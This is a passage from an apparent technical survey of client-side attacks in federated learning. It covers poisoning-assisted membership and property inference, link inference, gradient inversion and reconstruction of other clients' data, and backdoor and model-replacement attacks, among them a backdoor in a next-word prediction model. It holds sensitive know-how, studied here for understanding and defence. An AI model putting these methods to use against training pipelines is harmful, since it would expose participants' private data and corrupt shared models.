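Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives a record's true label a probability of q. Gradient ascent lowers the model's score for the true label in proportion to 1 − q, while training on the wrong label lowers it in proportion to q. For the same step size, the wrong label lowers the score 99 times as much as gradient ascent at q = 0.99, but gradient ascent lowers it nine times as much as the wrong label at q = 0.1. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly on a record the model fits well and speeds up as the model gets worse, which may be part of why it is hard to calibrate. Training on a wrong label has most of its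 effect early and then levels off.

### Competing labels for one record

If another client has the record with its true label, its training pushes q back up in proportion to 1 − q. The two pushes balance when

q = v/(v + a)

where v is the total weight behind the true label and a is the weight behind the wrong one. Gradient ascent has no such balance point. The attacker's push and the victim's are then both proportional to 1 − q, so the stronger one keeps winning.

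Similar records in other clients' data also support the true label, even if nobody has the record itself. In the table, the record has a weight of 1 if a client has it, and the similar records have a combined weight of 0.5 or 2. The last two columns give q.

| Weight of similar records | Weight of the wrong label | q if no client has the record | q if one client has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 60% |
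| 0.5 | 2.5 | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 44% | 55% |

An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model still predicts the true label is right in the first and last rows. In the second row, the model predicts the wrong label even though a client has the record. In the third, similar records are enough to keep the model predicting the true label without the record itself. The best weight therefore differs from record to record, and an attacker with hundreds of targets can't easily tune it for each one.

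### Membership attacks with wrong labels

Mo and colleagues based their FedPoisonMIA attack on this idea. The attacker gives each of its target records a random wrong label, trains on them, and checks whether the global model goes back to classifying them correctly. The attacker also uses correctly labelled records to make its update look more like those of honest clients.

The table compares it with gradient ascent in the same tests as before, with one hostile client out of ten. The server simply averaged the updates, and all clients had similar data. The last two columns give the global model's accuracy on its own task.

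| Dataset | Gradient ascent, attack accuracy | FedPoisonMIA, attack accuracy | Model's accuracy, passive attacker | Model's accuracy, FedPoisonMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.7% | 91.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| STL10 | 80.7% | 90.0% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| FER2013 | 82.3% | 93.3% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

FedPoisonMIA beat gradient ascent by 7 to 19 percentage points and lowered the model's accuracy by at most 2.9 points. A server operator could easily mistake a drop that small for normal variation.

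Much of FedPoisonMIA's advantage must come from how it combines mislabelled records with ordinary ones, because wrong labels alone don't explain it. An earlier attack called AGREvader also uses wrong labels, but in the same tests it scored 80.4% on Texas100, 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on STL10, all slightly below gradient ascent. It did better than gradient ascent only on FER2013, with 88.3%.

The attacker in these tests also knows far more than a client normally would. It has the exact target records and their true labels, and it sees every honest client's gradient before choosing its own update. An attacker with that much access could use the methods available to a curious server, such as FedMIA, and would have less need to tamper with training.

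Mo and colleagues also tested an attacker that sees only the updates of the clients it controls. On Texas100, this version reached 84.3%, compared with 77.3% for gradient ascent and 58.7% for a passive attacker. This is better evidence about real clients, but the attacker controlled 20% of the clients (ten of 50) instead of 10%. As before, each attack's score comes from its best round.

False positives are still a problem. On Texas100, the stronger version flagged every member, but 17% of the records it flagged were non-members. Half of the targets were members, so it must have flagged about a fifth of the non-members. At that rate, if only one in 100 candidates were a member, fewer than 5% of the flagged records would be members.

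An attacker could succeed with less knowledge. *Poisoning-Assisted Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Luan, Bi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker that can only query the global model and knows nothing about the model's design or other clients' data. The attacker poisons the training and scores how the model's predictions for its target records change over time. Predictions for members, the records in other clients' training data, should be harder to change because honest clients keep training on those records. The attack separates members from non-members with an unsupervised method, so unlike the attack by Nasr and colleagues, it doesn't need a set of known members to learn from.

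Luan and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores competitive with most earlier attacks, so the main advance is that the attacker needs to know less.

If a record resists poisoning, an attacker can tell that someone trained on it but can't tell who. In *CMI*, Zheng and Li use targeted poisoning to test whether a chosen client has a record. They also warn that some assumptions in earlier membership attacks may be impractical in federated learning.

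### Measuring how common a property is

Wrong labels can also reveal how many of the other participants' records have a certain property. The attacker adds records with the property and gives them all the same label. The trained model predicts that label for records with the property if the honest data contains few of them, and predicts the honest labels if it contains many.

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) describes several small companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One of them, the attacker, wants to know how often the others' emails are negative in tone, which might reveal that their business is going badly. Suppose the honest companies supply 900 emails, and 20% of their negative emails are spam. The attacker adds 100 negative emails, all labelled "spam".

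If 10% of the honest emails are negative, there are 90 of them, of which 18 are spam and 72 are not. With the attacker's 100, the training data has 118 negative emails labelled "spam" and 72 labelled "not spam", so a good filter will classify a typical negative email as spam. If 30% are negative, there are 270, of which 54 are spam and 216 are not. Adding the attacker's 100 makes 154 labelled "spam" and 216 labelled "not spam", so the filter will classify a typical negative email as not spam.

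The attacker needs only that one prediction to tell the two situations apart. Without the added emails, the filter would have predicted "not spam" in both, because spam made up 20% of the honest companies' negative emails in each.

The attacker's label wins if its 100 emails outnumber the honest surplus of "not spam" labels, so it wins in the first case, where the surplus is 54, and loses in the second, where it is 162. With 50 emails it would lose in both cases, and with 200 it would win in both, so the answer would reveal nothing. More poisoning is therefore not always better. In one test on emails by Chase and colleagues, the attack's accuracy began to fall when the poisoned share reached about 30%.

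### The theorem behind the attack

The same calculation works for any kind of record with the property. Let p be the attacker's share of the training data, t the share of honest records with the property, and q the probability that an honest record of this kind has label 1. After poisoning, the probability of label 1 is

(p + t(1 − p) · q) / (p + t(1 − p))

In the example, p is 0.1, and the table shows how the result depends on q.

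| Honest probability of "spam" (q) | If 10% of honest emails are negative | If 30% are negative |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 31% |
| 20% | 62% | 42% |
| 40% | 72% | 56% |

The predicted label differs between the two cases in the first two rows, but an email that already had a 40% chance of being spam is labelled spam in both. The attacker has to query the model on emails whose label depends on which case is true.

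Chase and colleagues turned this into a theorem about an attacker who must decide whether the share of honest records with the property is t₀ or a larger value t₁. The attacker gives all its records label 1 and sees only the model's predicted labels. The theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, the learning algorithm produces a model whose error is within ε of the lowest possible, whether the training data is clean or poisoned.

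Define a record's certainty as c = 1 − 2q, so that c is 1 if the honest label is always 0, and 0 if both labels are equally likely. The attacker can use records that have the property and satisfy

(p + 2τt₁)/(t₁(1 − p)) < c ≤ (p − 2τt₀)/(t₀(1 − p))

where τ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. If these make up more than 2ε/τ of all records for some choice of τ, an attacker exists that gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ.

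In the spam example, with τ = 0.05, the usable emails have a certainty between 0.48 and 1, which corresponds to a spam probability below 26%. If the filter's error is within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible, the theorem requires more than 4% of all emails to be usable, which is plausible. If the error is within 1 point, the requirement rises to 40%, which is impossible at this margin because at most 30% of the emails are negative. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee only when the model is extremely close to the best possible, though the attack may still work without one.

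The attack exploits a model's ability to generalise well and adjust correctly to the data it receives, whereas privacy leaks are usually explained by a model memorising its training data. In the experiments, the attacker chose correctly every time against a network with one small hidden layer and 81% of the time against a network with five hidden layers. The attack's accuracy against the five-layer network rose to 92% when the network trained on 10,000 records instead of 1,000 and the attacker did more preparation.

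### What poisoning added in experiments

The attacker doesn't need to see the honest data, but it does need sample records with and without the property, and knowledge of the training algorithm and the features. In practice it can't calculate each record's certainty exactly, so Chase and colleagues estimated it by training a group of models and counting how many predicted each label. They then trained substitute models on simulated datasets with the two candidate shares of records that have the property, and used these models' predictions to choose which queries to rely on.

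The main tests used a model trained on 1,000 census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table compares the new attack with an earlier one that reads the model's parameters but doesn't poison its training data.

| Property and candidate shares | Labels only, no poisoning | Labels only, with poisoning | Parameters, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trait, 5% or 15% | 50% | 100% (5% poisoned) | 52% |
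| Women, 40% or 60% | 61% | 99% (3% poisoned) | 96% |
| Black people, 10% or 25% | 55% | 97% (5% poisoned) | 95% |

Poisoning greatly helps an outsider who sees only labels. A client in a federation already receives the parameters, so the last column is the better comparison for a client. For gender and race, poisoning added only two or three percentage points to the accuracy possible from the parameters alone. For the random trait, which was unrelated to income, it raised accuracy from chance to 100%. As with training a shared model on a second task, the attacker gains most when the model would otherwise not learn the property.

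Poisoning made the model predict label 1 (high earner) more often. As the attacker added more records, precision fell gradually and recall (the share of actual high earners that the model finds) tended to rise. Someone who checked only recall might think the model had improved.

### A cheaper attack that uses confidence scores

A predicted label changes only when a probability crosses 50%, so it doesn't show smaller differences. In the spam example, the filter labels the third kind of email as spam in both cases, with 72% confidence in one and 56% in the other. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) uses these confidence scores.

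The attacker trains at most four substitute models for each candidate share of records with the property, then measures the models' confidence on many such records. Poisoning reduces the spread of these scores and shifts them more when the property is rare. The attacker chooses a threshold between the two groups of scores and checks which side most of the real model's scores fall on.

This took 13.6 seconds, compared with 768.2 seconds for the earlier attack, which used 500 substitute models for each share. SNAP was also more accurate. With 3% of the training data poisoned, it was right 91% of the time about whether women made up 30% or 50% of the census data, while the earlier attack was right 57% of the time.

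The gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy for their attack at the same poisoning rate on a similar question, whether women made up 40% or 60%. Chaudhari and colleagues wrote their own version of that attack because the code wasn't public, although the original researchers helped them. SNAP also used confidence scores, while the earlier attack used only labels. When both were limited to labels, SNAP scored 98% on gender and the earlier attack 70%, but on race the scores were 100% and 97%.

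SNAP can also estimate a group's share of the training data without any candidate values. Construction workers made up 3.0% of one dataset, and the estimate was 32.6% without poisoning and 3.1% with 1% of the data poisoned. The attacker needed only eight poisoned records to detect with over 95% accuracy whether a rare group, such as people born in Germany, was present at all, because a few false labels can dominate a group that is otherwise absent.

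For large groups, poisoning lowered the F1 score on the model's own task by up to 8%. The lower poisoning rates that were enough for smaller groups had a negligible effect. SNAP worked less well against overfitted models, which fits the explanation that it exploits generalisation.

### From pooled data to federated rounds

Both property attacks were designed for pooled training, in which all participants hand over their records and someone trains a single model on them. Chase and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of Melis and colleagues, whose attacker sees the updates from every round.

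The basic calculation should still hold under FedSGD if every client takes part with all its data, because the weighted average of their gradients then equals the gradient on the pooled data. This makes p the attacker's weight in the average. If one of ten equally weighted clients trained only on mislabelled records, p would be 10%, as in the spam example. For a single phone among 6,500, p would be about 0.015%, which could matter only for an extremely rare property.

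The match is looser under FedAvg, because averaging the clients' models doesn't produce the same model as training on pooled data. The attacker's influence also fades in rounds it misses, as honest clients' updates counteract the false labels. To prepare the attack properly, the attacker might have to simulate a whole federation with each candidate share, which takes far more computation than training a few models on pooled data.

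The attacker can compare the global models from before and after it starts using false labels, and track how the honest clients respond from round to round. As in passive attacks with more than two participants, the result still describes all the honest clients as a group.

*Poisoning-Assisted Property Inference Attack Against Federated Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a property attack designed specifically for repeated rounds. The attacker changes labels in its own data to distort the model's decision boundary, the dividing line between records that receive different labels. This makes honest clients' updates reveal more about the property. The attacker then applies a classifier to the changes in the global model, much as a passive attacker does, so it needs example data with and without the property.

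The earlier example with glasses shows why mislabelling can help the attacker. A woman and a man with glasses gave errors of −0.4 and +0.4, which cancelled out in the gradient. Suppose the attacker labels everyone with glasses as a man, and the model comes to give people with glasses only a 20% chance of being women. The errors become −0.8 for the woman and +0.2 for the man. Multiplied by the feature value of 0.9, they give −0.72 and +0.18, which add up to −0.54 instead of zero. The false labels also make glasses useful for predicting the label, so training encourages the model to detect them. The drawback is that the model misclassifies more women with glasses, at least until honest clients' updates correct it.

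### Finding links between patients at different hospitals

Some datasets are graphs, in which each node is a person or document and a link joins two related nodes. A graph neural network combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so a prediction about one patient can depend on data about their relatives. A hospital might want to know whether one of its patients is related to someone treated elsewhere.

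Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks*, compare label flipping with gradient ascent as ways to infer links between nodes. The attacker waits until the global model has nearly finished training, then records the model's predictions for a set of target nodes. It poisons one node in its own data for several rounds and checks how much each target's prediction has changed. A large change suggests that the target is linked directly to the poisoned node, while a smaller change suggests that the two are connected through other nodes.

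The tests had five clients, one of them hostile, and the attack ran from round 250 to round 290 of 500. The table shows results for a standard type of graph network when the server simply averaged the updates. Precision is the share of inferred neighbours that were neighbours at the stated distance, up to three links away. Recall is the share of true neighbours whose distance the attack got right.

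| Dataset | Label flipping, precision | Label flipping, recall | Gradient ascent, precision | Gradient ascent, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 93.5% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 89.1% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| PubMed (citations) | 91.6% | 95.6% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| DBLP (papers and authors) | 86.9% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| IMDB (films and people) | 84.9% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 91.2% |

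Label flipping came within about three percentage points of gradient ascent on every dataset. Both did much better than LinkTeller, an earlier attack on links, which had a precision of 76.9% on Cora.

Yang and colleagues describe the label-flipping attacker as controlling only its own data and seeing only the model's outputs. But in their formula, the attacker uploads a weighted combination of several separately computed updates, which would also require control over the training software. The comparison is therefore not purely between altered data and a crafted update, and the results don't show how well false labels would work alone.

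In both versions, the attacker must have the poisoned node in its own data and be able to query the model about the targets. It doesn't need other clients' records, because it can set its thresholds by testing the attack on links in its own part of the graph.

Some of the attack's apparent success at finding links may come from recognising similar nodes. Flipping a label doesn't alter any node's features, so a target's prediction can change only because the model's parameters have changed. That change will affect any node that resembles the poisoned one, and papers that cite each other tend to cover similar topics. Comparing linked pairs with equally similar unlinked pairs would show how much of the success depends on the links themselves.

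On Cora, the model's training accuracy on the main task fell from about 95% to 71% while the attacker used gradient ascent, and it recovered only to between 83% and 85% after the attack stopped. An operator who monitored accuracy would almost certainly notice the drop. Yang and colleagues give these figures only for gradient ascent, so it is unclear whether label flipping does less damage.

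## How a client can reconstruct other clients' data

In a reconstruction attack, a client tries to recreate other clients' data without having seen it. In membership and property inference, the attacker already has a record or a property in mind and checks whether another client's data matches it. To reconstruct data, a client can either generate examples that the global model assigns to a class, or search for inputs that could have caused the change in the global model.

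### Generating examples of another client's class

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, proposed a reconstruction attack based on a GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. The generator then adjusts its parameters so that the discriminator classifies its images as real. With repetition, the generated images look more real, even though the generator never receives a real image. Hitaj and colleagues compare it to a police artist who sketches a suspect from a witness's feedback.

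An attacker with no real images of a class can't train a discriminator for it, so the attacker uses a copy of the global model, which can already recognise the class if another client has trained it to. Suppose the victim has handwritten 3s and 1s, the attacker has only 1s, and the model has a spare label that nobody else uses. The attack runs as follows.

1. The victim trains the model on its 3s and 1s and uploads the result.
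2. The attacker downloads the model, generates images and checks how likely the model thinks each one is to be a 3. It adjusts the generator to raise that probability.
3. The attacker adds the generated images to its own data under the spare label, trains on everything and uploads the result.
4. The victim trains again, and the cycle repeats.

Without step 3, the attack would be passive. The false label makes the victim's training more revealing. If the model gives a real 3 a 95% probability of being a 3, the error is only 0.05 and the victim's training barely changes the model. After the attacker has trained on lookalikes with the spare label, the model might give the same image a 60% probability of being a 3 and 40% of belonging to the spare class. The error is then 0.4, eight times as large, and the victim's training makes the model rely more on whatever details distinguish real 3s from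 generated ones, which the generator can use to improve. In effect, the two clients are training a discriminator together, where the victim supplies the real images and the attacker supplies the fakes.

Hitaj and colleagues first tested the attack with two participants and a standard set of handwritten digits. The victim had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The attacker's generator produced images of the victim's digits. The researchers repeated the test with participants uploading and downloading as little as 10% of the parameters. They also tested the attack on 400 photos of 40 people. In the largest test, 40 honest participants each had photos of a different person, and an attacker with no photos generated a face resembling the victim's.

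An experiment compared the attack on 0s and 3s with and without the false label. The reconstructed images were clearer with the label, even after only 50 passes over each participant's data. The comparison was made by eye, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The participants in these experiments updated the model in turn, so averaging didn't dilute the attacker's upload. Hitaj and colleagues didn't test the attack with averaged updates, but they argued that it should work equally well in federated learning. They also argued that secure aggregation wouldn't stop it, because the attacker needs only the global model.

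### A typical face or a real photo

Melis and colleagues object that this attack produces a typical member of a class and doesn't recover anyone's training data. They see no evidence that the generator can distinguish a training image from other images in the same class.

The objection matters least when every image in a class shows the same person's face, because a typical member then looks like all of that person's photos, including those in the training data. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their generated face was not a training image, but they consider it close enough to be a serious privacy violation. An attacker who didn't know what the person looked like would find out, and might also learn that they wear glasses, but still wouldn't have any particular photo, with its background and the other people in it.

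The same method reveals far less about the class "female" in a gender classifier. When Melis and colleagues ran it, they got only generic female faces. These faces may look just as real as those in the one-person case, so realism is a poor measure of how much an attack reveals. The similarity between members of the class matters more.

A typical example of a class can still reveal sensitive information. Hitaj and colleagues describe a victim whose records all belong to cancer patients. The attacker would generate patients who don't exist but who all have cancer, and would so learn what kind of data the victim has. They also consider a class with a meaningless label, such as "jj3h221f". When they targeted a class of about 6,000 horse photos, the generated images suggested that it contained animals, probably horses.

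The digit experiments are weak evidence that the attack reveals anything more specific. Hitaj and colleagues displayed each generated digit next to the most similar training image. But the dataset has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so one of them will probably resemble any well-formed 3, even one written by somebody who contributed no data. A better test would also compare the generated digit with images kept out of training. If the digit were just as close to those, the attack would have revealed only what that digit generally looks like.

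Melis and colleagues also note that the active attack assumes one participant holds all the data for the target class, and they know of no real deployment where this is true. If several clients had photos of the same class, the generator would presumably learn a mixture of them.

### Searching for inputs that match a gradient

Gradient inversion aims at the actual training records. The attacker starts with a random input, computes the gradient it would produce, and compares this with the gradient it observed. It then adjusts the input to bring the two closer together. In the simplest version, it looks for the input x that minimises

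‖∇L(x, y; w) − g‖²

where g is the observed gradient, w the model's parameters and y the label, which the attacker can often work out from the gradient of the last layer. For images, attackers usually add a penalty for noisy pictures.

A small linear model shows how this works and why averaging makes it harder. The model has two weights, both 0, and should output 1 for every record. With the loss ½(w·x − 1)², the gradient on a record x is −x. If the victim's record is (2, 1), the gradient is (−2, −1). A first guess of (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), which is off by 1 in the first entry. Raising the first entry of the guess to 2 makes the gradients match and recovers the record.

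Suppose another client has the record (0, 3), and the attacker sees only the average of the two gradients, (−1, −2). A search for one record finds (1, 2), which matches the average exactly, though no client has that record. A search for two records could find the true pair, but it could equally find (1, 1) and (1, 3). In a real network, the attacker has many more numbers to match, which rules out many false answers, but also has many more values to find.

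*Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these attacks, reports that passive servers can generally recover single images accurately but struggle with larger batches and larger images. A client has a harder task than a server because it never sees another client's gradient separately. With ten clients and batches of 32, subtracting its own gradient from the aggregate leaves it with a mixture of gradients from the other nine clients' 288 images. The survey therefore describes aggregation as a natural defence against passive inversion.

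Since the early attacks on single images, researchers have extended gradient inversion to large batches and text, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). They have also used generative models to improve the reconstructed images. The attacker then searches only images that a pre-trained generator can produce, so the results tend to look realistic. *GUIDE* (2025) notes that the attacker needs data similar to the victim's to train the generator. Some of the detail in a sharp reconstruction may therefore come from the attacker's own data.

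### Sabotaging the model to help inversion

Yue and colleagues combined gradient inversion with sabotage of training by a maliciously curious client. Their theoretical bound is more favourable to the attacker when the model is poorly trained, probably because a record's contribution to the gradient is the model's error on that record multiplied by features. A record that the model already fits well therefore contributes almost nothing. If the attacker holds back training, the errors stay large, which keeps the records' contributions large.

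In the experiments, sabotage gave lower errors than passive inversion, and some defences improved the reconstructions. But a lower error doesn't necessarily mean that a real training image can be identified from the reconstruction. General sabotage also enlarges all clients' gradients, so it doesn't obviously help the attacker separate one record from the rest.

*Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed an attack that deals directly with the mixing of gradients. The attacker makes the model bad at one class while keeping it good at all the others, so that the target class dominates the combined gradient. A later version of the work, *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes three steps.

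1. The attacker prepares a malicious model that fails on the target class. One way is to wait until the global model has almost finished training, then use gradient ascent on images of the class and ordinary training on other images. If the attacker has no images of the class, it first generates rough ones by searching for inputs that the global model assigns to it.
2. It uploads updates that pull the global model towards the malicious one. Each update also contains a genuine gradient, and the attacker adjusts the mixture to resemble the previous round's overall change.
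3. It runs gradient inversion on the change in the global model in every later round. It can't choose a particular image or know in advance whether a round includes the target class.

For example, suppose eight honest clients each train on 32 images, and only one of the 256 images belongs to the target class. If the images' gradients point in unrelated directions and differ in size only because the model's error varies between images, the combined gradient of the other 255 images is about √255 ≈ 16 times the size of a single image's gradient. The table shows what is available to the attacker.

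| State of the model | Error on the target image | Error on each other image | Combined size of the other 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor on every class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Poor on the target class only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

In the first case, the other images' signal is 16 times as large as the target's. In the second, the target's signal is about six times as large as theirs, so the attacker can treat the whole gradient as if it came from one image. This is why Wei and colleagues attack late in training, while Yue and colleagues try to prevent the model from training well.

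### How good the pictures are

Wei and colleagues tested their attack on three image collections with 10 to 50 clients, about 20% of them hostile. The attack by Yue and colleagues requires less, needing only one hostile client, although Wei and colleagues report that 7.5% could be enough for theirs. The table shows results for ten clients when the attacker had no images of the target class and the server used no robust aggregation. SSIM (structural similarity) compares patterns of brightness in two images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. The columns for earlier attacks give the best score among three methods.

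| Dataset | Images per client | PSNR, earlier attacks | PSNR, Wei and colleagues | SSIM, earlier attacks | SSIM, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 0.006 | 0.299 |
| TinyImageNet | 32 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 0.007 | 0.301 |
| CalTech256 | 8 | 5.2 | 15.3 | 0.004 | 0.320 |

The earlier attacks produced only noise, while the new one produced pictures with recognisable content, but its PSNR values are low. On CIFAR-100, a plain grey picture would score about 11 against an average image, roughly the same as the attack. The SSIM scores are better evidence of a resemblance, though they are far from 1. Each score also appears to describe a single example image, so it gives little idea of how often the attack works.

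The models in these tests had almost memorised their training data. Before the attack, the CIFAR-100 model correctly classified 99.98% of its training images but only 69.8% of new ones. This helps the attacker, because the errors on all the other training images are close to zero and so hide little of the target's gradient. If clients kept collecting new images, the errors on those would be larger and would hide more of it.

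The attack seems to have reduced the model's overall performance in some of Wei and colleagues' experiments, although they say it generally doesn't. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on new images fell from 69.8% to 64.9% when the attacker had no images of the target class, and to 62.0% when it had data for that class and some others. Losing one class out of 100 would lower accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so the attack must also have made the model worse at recognizing other classes.

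The main tests included only one target image per round. When a round had two or four, the reconstruction of one image sometimes contained features from a similar one. The results also got worse when the same classes were concentrated in a few clients' data, partly because several target images were then more likely to occur together.

### What counts as recovering a real record

A reconstruction should match a particular training record more closely than it matches other members of the same class. Shi and colleagues describe a measure that comes close to testing this, the share of reconstructions whose most similar real image is the original. In the strictest version, the search covers the training and validation images of all clients. A generic female face would almost always fail such a test.

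It also matters whether the attacker can tell that a reconstruction has succeeded. Researchers can compare it with the original image, but a real attacker doesn't have the original. If two people's photos have blended into one plausible face, the attacker may have no way to tell.

The attack by Hitaj and colleagues doesn't meet the first condition. The attack by Wei and colleagues comes closer to meeting it, because its pictures share content with particular training images. But they measured similarity only to the originals, using PSNR, SSIM and a similar score based on a neural network's internal values. Without a comparison with other images of the same class, it is hard to know how much of the resemblance is specific to the original. Their attacker also can't verify what it has found.

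The clearest example of a client recovering real records is a passive attack on text from *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026). It recovered exact sentences from the combined gradient of several clients. The attack works in five steps.

1. The attacker subtracts its own gradient and lists the words whose embeddings other clients changed, as in the membership attack by Melis and colleagues.
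2. It builds candidate sentences from these words, one word at a time. The gradient of the model's output layer indicates which word followed which beginning, and the language model itself helps by favouring fluent text.
3. It computes the gradient that each complete candidate would produce and compares it with the observed one, word by word.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has confirmed.
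5. It repeats the search on what is left, until it finds nothing new.

Step 3 gives the attacker the check that image attacks lack. If a client trained on a sentence, each word's share of the gradient should appear in the total at the same scale. For "the patient has a rash", the attacker might find "patient", "has" and "rash" all at a scale of 0.01, which supports the candidate sentence. Scales of 0.01, 0.3 and −0.02 would count against it. Common words such as "the" may not match, because other sentences also contribute to their gradients. The method therefore requires only three matching words, including one near the end to make sure the sentence is complete.

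In one test, four other clients each trained on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens (words or parts of words). The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and accepted no false ones. It found 51 in the first pass and 49 more after subtracting those. Three earlier attacks, all designed for servers, recovered no exact sentences in any of the paper's tests. The strongest of them depends on the number of tokens being smaller than the number of values the model uses to represent each token. This model used 768 values per token, while the combined gradient covered up to 2,048 tokens.

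Text suits this kind of attack because it consists of a limited set of words. The attacker can try exact candidates one at a time, and a correct sentence gives a nearly exact match. A reconstructed image can be slightly wrong in every pixel, so the attacker usually gets an approximation.

The text attack also has limits. With 512 sentences of up to eight tokens, it recovered only 41% to 43% of them, though it accepted no false ones. It found every email when the maximum length was between 16 and 48 tokens. At a maximum of 64 tokens, however, 20% of the texts it accepted were ones nobody had written, and at 96 tokens a third were.

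The main tests also used language models with an unusual design, in which two operations in each layer run in parallel instead of in sequence. A reduced version of the attack worked on the more common design, but less precisely. In the basic setup, each client sends a single gradient for the whole model, although Shrikanth and colleagues report the same recovery rate in 20 tests that varied the number of local steps and the learning rate. Adding random noise to the gradients reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level they tried. Because the attack works on a combined gradient, it can't show which client a sentence came from unless the text itself reveals it.

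## Lowering accuracy or planting chosen behaviour in the shared model

Some active clients only want to change how the global model behaves, not to learn about other clients' data. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of input. A targeted attack changes its predictions for inputs the attacker has chosen, such as photos of one kind of car. A backdoor changes its predictions for inputs that contain a trigger, like the payment phrase in the fraud-detection example. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic backdoors, whose trigger is an ordinary feature such as stripes in the background, from artificial ones, which require someone to add a mark to the input. Many researchers use "backdoor" for any targeted attack.

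### Flipped labels and reversed updates

The simplest way to poison a model with altered data is label flipping, in which the attacker gives its records wrong labels and then trains normally. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a common rule changes label y to 9 − y, so a 2 becomes a 7. This lowers overall accuracy. A targeted attack might relabel only the 7s as 1s.

A client can also train honestly and then reverse the sign of its update. In the one-parameter example, honest training moves client C's model from 0 to 1. If C uploads −1 instead, the global model after the round is 2 rather than 2.5. If C also multiplies the reversed change by ten, the global model ends up at −0.25, which is further from the best value of 5 than its starting value of 0.

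Flipped labels can't produce an arbitrarily large update, because the error in a predicted probability can't exceed 1. To make the update larger, the attacker needs more mislabelled records or more training steps. In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), ten clients trained a model to recognise sketches, and label flipping became effective only when the attacker relabelled most of the drawings in the targeted class.

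### One client's share of the average

If 100 clients have equal weight, each contributes 1/100 of the average. An attacker who wants to turn the global model w into a model x of its own can make up for this by uploading a change of 100 · (x − w). The server then computes

w + (1/100) · [100 · (x − w) + S] = x + S/100

where S is the sum of the other clients' changes. Late in training these changes mostly cancel out, so the new global model is almost exactly x. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement.

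The enlarged update is easy to notice for anyone who looks at the individual updates, though secure aggregation would hide it from the server. Suppose training in the one-parameter example has settled at 5 and an attacker among 100 clients wants to move the model to 8. The attacker would have to upload a change of 300, while clients A, B and C, starting from 5, would upload changes of −0.5, 2.5 and −1.5.

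A server can also limit the size of every update without looking for attackers. If an update Δ is larger than a limit M, the server shrinks it to that size:

Δ → Δ · min(1, M/‖Δ‖)

With a limit of 3, honest clients in the example lose nothing, but the attacker now moves the average by only 0.03 per round. It would need 100 rounds to reach 8 even if nobody pushed back, and the other clients do push back. Suppose their records average 5, and one local step removes half of any deviation d from that value. Each round then changes the deviation to

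d − 0.99 · 0.5 · d + 0.03 = 0.505 · d + 0.03

which settles at about 0.06. The attacker can take part in every round forever and never get the model past 5.06.

### Why rare inputs are easier to corrupt

The result is different for a parameter that no honest client trains, such as the embedding of a word that nobody else uses. No honest update reverses the attacker's change of 0.03 per round, so the parameter moves by 3 after 100 rounds. Overall accuracy depends on inputs that honest clients train on constantly, while behaviour on rare inputs may depend partly on parameters that those clients barely change.

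Most weights in a real network affect many kinds of input, but the network can still treat rare inputs separately. Suppose a layer produces the features (1, 0) for ordinary images and (1, 1) for a rare kind. Changing the weight on the second feature then alters the output only for the rare images. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved a more general result. It applies to networks that an attacker could fool by slightly altering the inputs, provided a layer's internal values for different inputs are linearly independent. In such a network, some change to the layer's weights has the same effect on the chosen inputs and none on the ordinary ones. The size of this change is at most

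ε · √n / ρ

where ε is the size of the alteration to the inputs and n is the number of chosen inputs. The value of ρ is small when the layer barely distinguishes some inputs from others, so the guarantee is strongest for inputs that look unlike everything else.

### The first backdoor results

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement in 2018 on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained a network on CIFAR-10, and the server picked ten of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or were in front of a striped wall. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, and the attacker wanted it to end a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Each upload had a weight of 1/100 in both tasks, so the attacker multiplied its change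 to the model by 100.

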